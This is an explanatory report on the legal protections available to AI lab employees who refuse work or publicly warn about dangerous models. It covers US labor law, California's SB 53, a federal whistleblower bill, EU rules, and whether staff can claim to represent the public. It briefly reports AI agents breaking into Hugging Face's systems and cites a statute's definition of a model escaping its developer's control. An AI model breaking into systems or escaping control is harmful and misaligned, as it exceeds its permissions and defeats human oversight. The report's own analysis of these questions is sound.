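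Workers may lose legal protection for public criticism even if they mention the labor dispute behind it. Workers at a Minneapolis sandwich franchise who wanted paid sick leave put up posters of two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one. On the posters, they asked if customers could tell the difference. The owner fired six of the workers. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the posters weren't protected because they suggested that the food was unsafe.

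A letter calling a model dangerous similarly criticizes the employer's product. The *MikLin* ruling doesn't bind the appeals court that covers California, and the researchers could argue that a warning about a real danger isn't disloyal. But employers would cite both cases, and the ruling in *Jefferson Standard* didn't depend on the leaflets being false.

California law may help where the federal act doesn't. It bars employers from controlling or punishing employees' political activity, which the state's highest court has interpreted to include publicly supporting a cause. A letter asking Congress to regulate the model might be protected, though no court appears to have decided such a case about an AI lab.

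### Could a union bargain over a model's release?

If the researchers had a recognized union, the company would have to negotiate with it in good faith over mandatory subjects such as pay and hours, though neither side would have to agree to anything. Either side could propose terms on any other lawful subject, which lawyers call permissive, but the other could refuse to discuss them.

The distinction comes from *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958). A manufacturer refused to sign any contract unless it left out the national union and required a vote of all employees, including nonmembers, on the company's last offer before a strike. Both demands were permissive subjects, so the Supreme Court held that the company couldn't make them a condition of a deal. The same rule applies to unions, so a lab's union would violate the Act if it held up a contract by insisting on a veto over releases.

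Two later cases make it unlikely that a release is a mandatory subject of bargaining. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees who would do the same work in the same plant. But in an influential separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that employers needn't bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as what to invest in.

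In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a cleaning company didn't have to bargain over its decision to end a nursing home contract after a fee dispute, which cost 35 people their jobs. It had to bargain only over the effects on the workers. For decisions that directly cost jobs but are mainly about profitability, the Court required bargaining only if the benefit to labor relations outweighed the burden on the business. It saw even less reason to require bargaining over choices about "product type and design", because they affect employment only indirectly.

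| Subject at a lab | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Weekend work before a launch | Mandatory |
| Discipline for refusing to work on a model | Mandatory |
| Using AI to rate employees' performance | Mandatory |
| Replacing researchers with AI agents | Disputed, though the effects on staff are mandatory |
| Which safety tests a model must pass | Permissive, unless the danger is to staff |
| When to release a model | Permissive |
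| An employee seat on the safety committee | Permissive |

The union could still influence a release by bargaining over mandatory subjects. If it won limits on weekend work, for example, the company might have to postpone a launch or hire more people. The union could also win a rule barring managers from punishing employees who refuse to sign off on tests they consider inadequate.

This is a wider range than the pay, hours and holidays in British law. A promise in a US union contract is also normally enforceable in court or arbitration, so a lab that voluntarily agreed to a pledge on model testing couldn't drop it mid-contract without facing a claim for breach.

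### Could the company set up a staff safety council?

After firing the twelve employees, the company might want to show that it listens to its staff. It could invite researchers to elect a safety council, pay the members for their time and let them question executives each month. A German company could do this easily, but a US company has to consider section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act.

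Section 8(a)(2) forbids employers from dominating or financially supporting a "labor organization". The term covers any committee that includes employees and exists, even partly, to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones.

The best-known modern case is *Electromation* (1992). After employees complained about changes to pay and attendance rules, an Indiana maker of electrical parts created five committees on subjects such as absenteeism, smoking and pay. Management decided each committee's topics and size. The Board ruled that the committees were labor organizations and that the company had unlawfully dominated them, even though it hadn't set them up to defeat a union. Congress passed a bill in 1996 to allow more such committees, but President Clinton vetoed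 it.

A council that discussed only whether models were safe for the public probably wouldn't be a labor organization, because that subject doesn't concern working conditions. Model releases aren't a mandatory subject of bargaining for the same reason. But the council would find it hard to avoid discussing working conditions. If it found testing inadequate, it might ask for more testers, which is a workload issue, or for protection for a colleague who had reported a failure, which is a disciplinary issue.

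The Board has also approved some committees that make decisions themselves, because a committee that doesn't have to ask management for anything isn't "dealing" with it. A council that could order another week of tests would therefore be legally safer than one that could only recommend it, at least if the council also made its other decisions itself. But a lab might argue that members with the power to order tests had become managerial employees, like the Yeshiva professors.

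The National Labor Relations Board can act only after someone files a charge, and its usual remedy is an order to disband the committee, without a fine. The law is therefore a weak reason for a lab not to try a council on model safety, but a better reason not to copy the employer-funded German works council, which bargains over working hours.

### California's whistleblower protection

Some of the twelve might have done better to report the danger than to publish it. California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If three of the researchers test models for dangerous abilities, they would probably qualify, as would the member of the release committee. The others, who make the model more capable, might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*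 (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use the law and weakened its safeguards.

Covered employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

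- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The researchers' fear about biological weapons fits the first of these, but a model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fit none. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it wouldn't cover most objections to military work.

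An employee can report to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. A letter to the public uses none of these channels, so SB 53 wouldn't protect the twelve for publishing it.

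SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. This standard matters because employers nearly always give another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating against him.

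Researchers who aren't covered employees can use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. It protects employees who tell the government, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework violates the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Any of the twelve could therefore report that the company had skipped a promised test, without having to show that 50 people might die.

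Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. If the framework forbade release without the missing test, a researcher who refused to help with the launch would have a much stronger claim than one who refused only because they thought the model was too dangerous. But the company writes the framework, so this protection depends on what the company chooses to put in it.

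SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on its whistleblower provisions yet. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly figures on the reports it has reviewed.

### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who warn about dangerous but legal AI. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned a federal agency beforehand that the company's agents might break into Hugging Face's systems.

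Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would change this. He introduced it on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and would not have to predict a particular number of deaths. They could take the report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager who can act on it. An employee who proved retaliation could get their job back and receive double back pay.

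The bill's supporters also want it to be stronger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that a report of danger counts only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could point to even a superficial response and argue that the employee had no protection. They also note that the bill doesn't clearly cover unvested shares or visa status, and that it leaves out employees of independent groups that test a lab's models.

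The bill also doesn't protect people who refuse an order or go to the public. If it had been law when the twelve acted, it would have protected them for telling a senator about the model, but not for the refusal and the letter that got them fired.

A separate draft bill, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on AI whistleblowers. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Because SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, lab staff could gain a federal right but lose some of their rights under California law.

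Congress has been slow to pass AI legislation of any kind. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of early December, there was no public sign that any version of the whistleblower proposal had become law. Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

### The European Union

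EU law gives more protection than US law to people who go public. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and people who help them report. The directive has applied to violations of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports.

A researcher in a lab's Paris office could report internally or to the authorities. If they got no appropriate response, normally within three months, they could go to the press. They could do so immediately if they reasonably believed the public was in imminent or manifest danger. If the company then fired them, it would have to prove it had another reason.

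The directive covers dangers only when they involve a violation of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A dangerous release will therefore involve a violation more often in the EU than in the United States. It is unclear whether an employee in San Francisco could rely on the directive, even if the company sells the model in Europe.

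### Trade secrets

A researcher who warns about a model by revealing how it works may break a confidentiality agreement or trade-secret law, even if the warning is justified. The company can also fire the researcher for the disclosure without proving that it objected to the warning. OpenAI, for example, cited mishandling of sensitive information when it dismissed three employees in October 2026.

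The labor act lets employees discuss their working conditions, and a company can't treat that as a breach of confidentiality. The act doesn't give them a right to publish test data or training methods. The twelve could write that they worked 80-hour weeks and feared punishment for reporting failures, but they might lose their protection if they quoted the failed test.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law when they confidentially give a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would cover evidence that a lab had broken its safety framework, but it wouldn't clearly cover evidence of a danger that no law forbids.

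SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making a protected report. These employees can therefore send secret results to California's attorney general, who must keep trade secrets out of the yearly figures. The federal bill would stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against protected disclosures. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also ban agreements that discourage such disclosures, because an employee who has signed one may never ask a lawyer whether it is enforceable.

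Only the EU rules clearly allow whistleblowers to make some trade secrets public. A whistleblower who meets the conditions for going to the press can reveal a secret if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose the violation.

### A weakened labor board

The ten researchers with a possible claim under the labor act would have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The board's general counsel would then decide whether to bring a case, and the researchers couldn't take the claim to court themselves.

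The National Labor Relations Board went 345 days without enough members to issue decisions after President Trump fired a member, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *the NLRB is starting to roll back worker protections*. California passed a law in 2025 to let its own labor board handle some private-sector cases, but a federal judge blocked it.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can now decide cases again. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm James Macy and reappoint David Prouty (Harrison 2026, *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB*, in the left-wing outlet People's World). Macy is the third Republican member, and by tradition the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* expected the Board to start reconsidering union-friendly decisions from the Biden years. One it might reconsider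 is *McLaren Macomb* (2023), which bars employers from offering ordinary employees severance agreements with broad non-disparagement clauses. The agency is also short of money and has closed its Memphis office to save some, according to Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*.

Winning might not bring the researchers much. The Board can order a company to rehire them with back pay, but it subtracts what they earned elsewhere and can't impose a fine. A researcher on $1.2 million a year who found an equally well-paid job after a month would get about $100,000. That wouldn't deter a large lab, though the order to take the researcher back might embarrass it.

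The case most like that of the twelve ended without a ruling on whether the employees were protected. In 2022 SpaceX fired employees who had helped write an open letter criticizing Elon Musk's public behavior. The Board's prosecutors accused the company of breaking the labor act, and SpaceX sued, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional. In August 2025 a federal appeals court in New Orleans found that SpaceX was likely to win that argument and kept the Board's case on hold. In February 2026 the Board dropped the case, after another agency concluded that SpaceX was covered by the separate labor law for railroads and airlines.

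Nobody ruled on whether the labor act protected the SpaceX letter. The AI developer xAI has since merged with SpaceX, so its staff might face the same argument about which law applies to them. Other labs that do business in Texas could make the constitutional argument in the same courts.

A case about YouTube Music also left unclear when a lab must bargain with contractors. The National Labor Relations Board had ruled that Google jointly employed YouTube Music staff hired through the outsourcing firm Cognizant, and so had to bargain with their union. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the ruling because Google's contract with Cognizant had ended. A lab could avoid a similar ruling by letting a contract expire while the case is still in the courts.

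### How much protection each act would have

The table assumes an employee in California who isn't a supervisor or manager, except where it states otherwise.

| Act | Likely protection | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Walking out together over conditions that harm staff | Strong, but the company can hire permanent replacements | Settled |
| Refusing one project while working on others | Weak, unless the work would break the law | Partial strikes settled; **untested** for an AI model |
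| Publishing a letter about hours and discipline | Good, if it reveals no secrets and doesn't attack the product | Mostly settled |
| Publishing a letter only about danger to the public | Weak under the labor act; perhaps some under California's political-activity law | **Untested** at a lab |
| Signing either letter as a team's supervisor | None under the labor act | Settled |
| Signing either letter as a member of a release committee | Perhaps none under the labor act | **Untested** |
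| Asking, through a union, for a vote on releases | Lawful to ask, but the company can refuse to discuss it | Fairly clear from older cases; **untested** for AI models |
| Serving on a company-run council about model safety | The council is probably lawful if it avoids working conditions | **Untested** |
| Reporting a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general | Strong for staff who manage such risks | **Untested** in court |
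| Reporting that the lab broke its safety framework | Good for any employee who tells the state or a manager | **Untested** for AI frameworks |
| Telling a member of Congress about a danger that breaks no law | Little now; strong if the federal bill passes | **Untested** |
| Giving secret test results to a reporter | Very little in the US; sometimes protected in the EU | **Untested** for AI models |

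## Do lab employees represent the public interest?

Legal protection can make it safer for lab employees to speak, but it doesn't settle whom they speak for. Saying that they represent the public interest involves three claims: that they know things the public needs to know, want what the public wants, and are entitled to speak for it. Any of these can be true without the others. A bookkeeper who discovers that a company is cheating its investors knows something the investors need to hear, but may not care about them and has no right to vote their shares.

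### What employees see, and what most of them don't

Lab employees learn about some failures long before the public does. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. Executives told staff at a meeting that April, so hundreds of employees knew about the breach. The public found out only in July 2024, from the New York Times, and until then no outside overseer could have asked about it.

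Labs also keep secrets from their own staff. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the project. Labs have good reason for this secrecy, since a rival or a foreign government might pay well for their methods. But because of it, most employees know little more than an outsider about any particular danger. At Google DeepMind, many researchers hadn't heard that the company was negotiating with the Pentagon.

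The strength of a staff letter as evidence depends partly on how many signers have direct knowledge of its subject. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and 50 of them have seen the results of a test. If 500 employees chosen at random sign a letter about the test, only about five of them will have seen the results. The letter would be better evidence if it included the number of signers with direct knowledge, though that could help the company identify them.

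Employees are also more reliable about what a model has done than about what the next one will do. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock", even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Employees also have no special insight into what happens after a release.

### What the shares are worth

Whether employees want what the public wants depends partly on what they own. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. At that price, its employees' stock options and restricted stock units (shares they receive only if they stay long enough) were worth about $232.5 billion before tax, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion of that to exercise the options.

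Divided among roughly 5,300 employees, this comes to about $44 million each, but a few early hires hold much of it. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. The typical employee therefore probably has closer to $10 million.

The restricted stock units matter most to someone thinking of speaking out, because an employee who quits or is fired could lose any that haven't vested. None had vested when trading began, and they averaged about $16 million per employee.

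Employees also can't sell their stock quickly. Non-founders could sell up to 10 percent on the first day and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). Many can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A public warning that lowered the share price this winter would cost them money before they could sell those shares.

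OpenAI is still private, but its staff have had several chances to sell their shares. In August 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, after a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). 李 reported in *IPO前再套现* that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Сарычева reported in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that the listing might not happen until 2027.

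These sales can make employees more independent. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign or hire a lawyer. But an employee who has sold a fifth of their shares still has a financial stake in the company through the other four-fifths. Google DeepMind staff whose shares are in Alphabet have less at stake in any one model, because Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and much else.

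### What a six-month delay might cost

Suppose an employee has 100,000 unvested shares, which vest evenly over four years, and sells each batch as it vests. The shares trade at $83. Releasing a new model now would raise the price to $100, making the 100,000 shares worth $10 million. All of these figures except the $83 are invented.

A six-month delay could turn out in several ways. The last column shows how high the chance of an accident after an immediate release would have to be for the delay to be in the employee's financial interest, assuming that an accident would cut the price to $50 and that six more months of testing would remove the risk.

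| After the delay | Value of the shares | Cost of the delay | Chance of an accident needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises to $100, six months late | $9.8 million | $212,500 | 4% |
| A rival takes the customers, and the price stays at $83 | $8.3 million | $1.7 million | 34% |
| A rival takes the customers, and the price falls to $70 | $7 million | $3 million | 60% |

If no rival takes advantage, only the 12,500 shares that vest during the delay don't get the higher price, so the employee loses an eighth as much as in the second row. Employees who hold shares therefore have much less reason to oppose a slowdown that covers every lab than one at their own lab alone. That may be part of why so many signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for a way to slow the whole industry.

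Owning shares can also give employees a reason to be careful, but only about accidents that would lower the share price. It wouldn't give them a reason to prevent a model from gradually making millions of people worse off without causing a scandal.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors, EconoTimes reported.

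### Pledges, resignations and shared danger

Many employees plan to give some of this money away. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one, and those pledged by newer employees one to one. The seven co-founders have promised 80 percent of their stock, but the company's filing calls those promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

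An employee who sincerely pledges stock to charity still has a reason to want a high share price. With the three-for-one match, a pledge of $1 million in stock sends $4 million to charity, so a 10 percent fall in the price costs the charity $400,000. If the employee thinks the donation will save lives, they might oppose a delay more strongly than a colleague who wants to buy a house.

Resignations are better evidence that an employee puts the public first, because the employee gives something up immediately. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about two months before its listing. But these are a few people out of thousands, and their choices are weak evidence about the colleagues who stayed.

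Employees would suffer from a global catastrophe like everyone else, so they have a personal reason for caution that the owners of a polluting factory may lack if they live upwind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

Their own safety may still be a weak reason for employees to support a delay, compared with the money they would lose. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the cost of a safety measure. By that standard, a delay that cut an employee's own risk of death by 1 in 1,000 would be worth about $13,000 to them, far less than the $212,500 it would cost them in the first row of the table. The same reduction across the US population would save about 340,000 lives on average. Most people care about other people's lives, and a rich person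 might value their own at more than $13 million. But an employee who thought only of themselves could oppose a delay even if its benefits to the country far exceeded its costs.

Because employees hold shares in the lab, outsiders should discount their silence more than their warnings. Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that employees, because of their shares, would warn the public only half the time if the model were dangerous, and 5 percent of the time if it were safe. A warning should then raise the regulator's estimate to 71 percent, but silence should lower it only to 12 percent.

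### How opinion compares

No published survey appears to have asked the public and a representative sample of lab staff the same questions. The nearest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers, many of whom work at universities. These surveys also predate July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and both groups may have changed their minds since.

AI researchers and the public appear to differ widely on how fast AI should progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38 percent said faster progress would. In a 2023 poll of American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The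 institute campaigns for regulation and asked a different question, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The same researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent. So a researcher can believe that the risk is far higher than any other industry would accept and still not want to slow down.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts, and asked both groups the same questions. Pew found the experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

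| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Government regulation is more likely to be too weak than too strict | 56% | 58% |

The two groups disagreed about almost everything except regulation. Much of the public would therefore agree with a lab employee who asks for stricter rules, but not with one who reassures people about their jobs. Gallup found similar support for regulation in 2025, when 80 percent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

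In Pew's survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. People may come to trust the industry that employs them, or people who distrust it may stay at universities. Either way, judging lab staff by a survey of academics probably makes them seem more critical than they are.

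Staff who oppose military work may be further from public opinion than they realize. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI researchers had little trust in national militaries to manage AI in the public interest. In an earlier survey of 2,000 Americans, the US military was among the institutions most trusted to develop AI. The Google employees who opposed the Pentagon contract may have been right, but they can't assume most Americans agreed.

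The letters and leaks of 2026 can't fill the gap in the surveys, because employees chose whether to take part. The 1,171 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* came from several companies, and even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only 22 percent of its staff. A lab could easily learn more by having an outside polling firm ask its employees Pew's questions anonymously, and publishing the answers broken down by job and size of shareholding.

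### Would a staff union want to go faster?

If researchers favor speed more than the public does, a union could make a lab less careful. Contributors to two online discussions raised this worry. One pointed out in *Unions for AI safety?* that some people had left Google for companies such as OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. Another, in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, compared lab staff with fossil-fuel workers, police officers and dockworkers, whose unions sometimes want things that are bad for everyone else.

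The person who proposed the union replied that unions have a long history of slowing or stopping work for safety, and said they knew of no union that had put acceleration first. American construction unions come close to being a counterexample, since they have lobbied to keep data centers going up quickly. Unions tend to slow work that hurts their members and support work that pays them, and frontier AI research does more to pay most of its workers than to hurt them.

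A better reply is that the union doesn't have to be more cautious than management, as long as having to bargain with it makes the company more cautious. Extra people with a right to ask questions may catch mistakes even if they rarely object. But this argument applies only inside the company. As another contributor noted, staff who were slightly more careful than their managers but less careful than legislators could still do harm by lobbying against regulation.

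The answer also depends on which employees join a union. One contributor argued that workers without stock options have more reason to be careful, since a slowdown might cost them a bonus while rapid progress could automate their jobs. That describes contractors, cleaners and office staff better than researchers. A union of all of a lab's workers might therefore be more cautious than a union of its engineers, though its members would know less about the models on average.

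Another concern is that companies would respond by rejecting cautious applicants. That would make recruiting harder, because good researchers are scarce and some of the best are worried about AI. US labor law also bars employers from refusing to hire someone for supporting a union, though it wouldn't protect an applicant rejected for wanting to slow AI down. Fore notes, however, that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Hiring for a sense of mission may bring in employees who worry about AI, but also ones who are convinced that their own company should be the one to build it.

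### Nobody elected them

Even if a survey found that lab employees agreed with the public on every question, that wouldn't entitle them to decide for the public, just as knowing exactly how people will vote doesn't entitle a pollster to cast their ballots.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. A representative may have authority from the people they represent, answer to them afterwards, resemble them, or act in their interests. Lab employees may sometimes act in the public's interests, but their employer, not the public, chooses them and can dismiss them.

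Lab employees don't resemble the public much. They are mostly highly educated people in a few expensive cities, and nearly every Anthropic employee is now a millionaire on paper. Most AI researchers are men, and in Pew's survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of female experts. On those figures, about 58 percent of a group that was four-fifths male would be optimistic, compared with about 50 percent of an evenly balanced one. Only 17 percent of the public was optimistic, so hiring more women would close only a small part of the gap.

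A model released in San Francisco affects people everywhere. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that, as a foreign national, he saw American support for its proposal as "existential". Labs employ many people from abroad, but these employees have no more authority to speak for their home countries than their American colleagues have to speak for the United States.

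Employees' lack of a mandate matters more as they gain influence. Curi reported that any deal the labs strike with the Trump administration, each other or foreign governments will also have to satisfy their top scientists. People who like the scientists' views may welcome this, but the scientists could use the same power against an elected government. If Congress passed a law to slow AI down, for example, they could threaten to leave for a country without one.

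Giving employees a formal vote wouldn't fix this, because even a vote on every model release would make the company answer to its staff rather than to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for something narrower, a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, with no right to profits and a vote only on "certain limited matters". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide.

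Employees need nobody's permission to speak for themselves, for example to say that they don't want to build weapons. It is a problem when they claim to speak for humanity while voicing a personal objection or a demand that would also protect their jobs.

### How engineers and doctors answer to the public

Like lab employees, engineers and doctors know things that the public can't easily check, and they earn money from work that can kill people. Their professions set formal duties rather than relying on good intentions alone. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association, requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life, they must tell their employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

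The association can't stop a bad engineer from working, but a state licensing board often can. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licenses of the two engineers responsible for the design. A license also helps an honest engineer resist an employer's pressure. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge can point out that signing would end their career, and the company will have trouble finding another licensed engineer to sign.

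Most American engineers have no such license, because many states, including California, exempt people who work on a manufacturer's own products. Software engineers have shown little interest in getting one. The national council of licensing boards introduced a professional exam for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The main computing societies also have codes of ethics, but a researcher they expelled could still train models.

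British medicine has stronger institutions. Doctors can't practice without a license from the General Medical Council, which exists by law to protect the public. Half the members of its governing council aren't doctors, and an independent tribunal can strike a doctor off the register. The doctors' trade union, the British Medical Association, is a separate body that negotiates their pay. A single union at an AI lab that claimed to speak for both the staff and the public would be trying to do both jobs, but its members would be paying it only to represent the staff.

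Even these institutions can react slowly. In the early 1990s the anesthetist Stephen Bolsin collected figures that suggested too many babies were dying after heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol. He raised the problem for years before the operations stopped. In 1998 the General Medical Council found three doctors guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck two off the medical register. One of the two was John Roylance, a doctor and the hospital trust's chief executive, who hadn't performed any of the operations but had failed to act on the warnings.

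If the heads of AI labs needed a license, a tribunal could do the same to one who ignored a safety team. But the tribunal would need a standard to judge by. Engineers broadly agree on how to calculate whether a walkway will hold, and surgeons can compare death rates between hospitals. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how much testing makes a frontier model safe enough to release. A tribunal could more easily start by enforcing honesty, punishing anyone who falsified a test result or hid one from a regulator.

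### Witness, internal check and representative

An employee can serve the public in different roles, and each needs something different to be legitimate.

| Role | What the employee does | What the role requires | How well lab staff fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Reports what they saw | Direct knowledge, and evidence that others can check | Well, if they had access |
| Internal check | Questions, delays or refuses work inside the company | Independence from managers and a clearly defined power | Fairly well, but their shares are a conflict of interest |
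| Representative of the public | Decides which risks the public should accept | Authority from the public, which can take it back | Badly |

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs are a good example of witnesses. In 1945 some of them formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, explained what the technology could do, and lobbied Congress for civilian control. The decision was left to elected politicians, and Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission the following year. A contributor to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* proposes a similar association for AI workers across companies. It wouldn't need to win a majority at any one lab, but it would lack a union's right to bargain.

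Suppose a lab's new model gives useful help with a biological weapon in 3 percent of test attempts, and a manager raises the permitted limit from 1 percent to 5 percent the day before release. A tester can act as a witness by reporting the result and the changed limit. An employee with the power to act as an internal check can delay the release until someone independent repeats the test. But neither has the authority to decide whether the public should accept a 3 percent failure rate in return for, say, faster medical research, because that decision belongs to people the public can remove.
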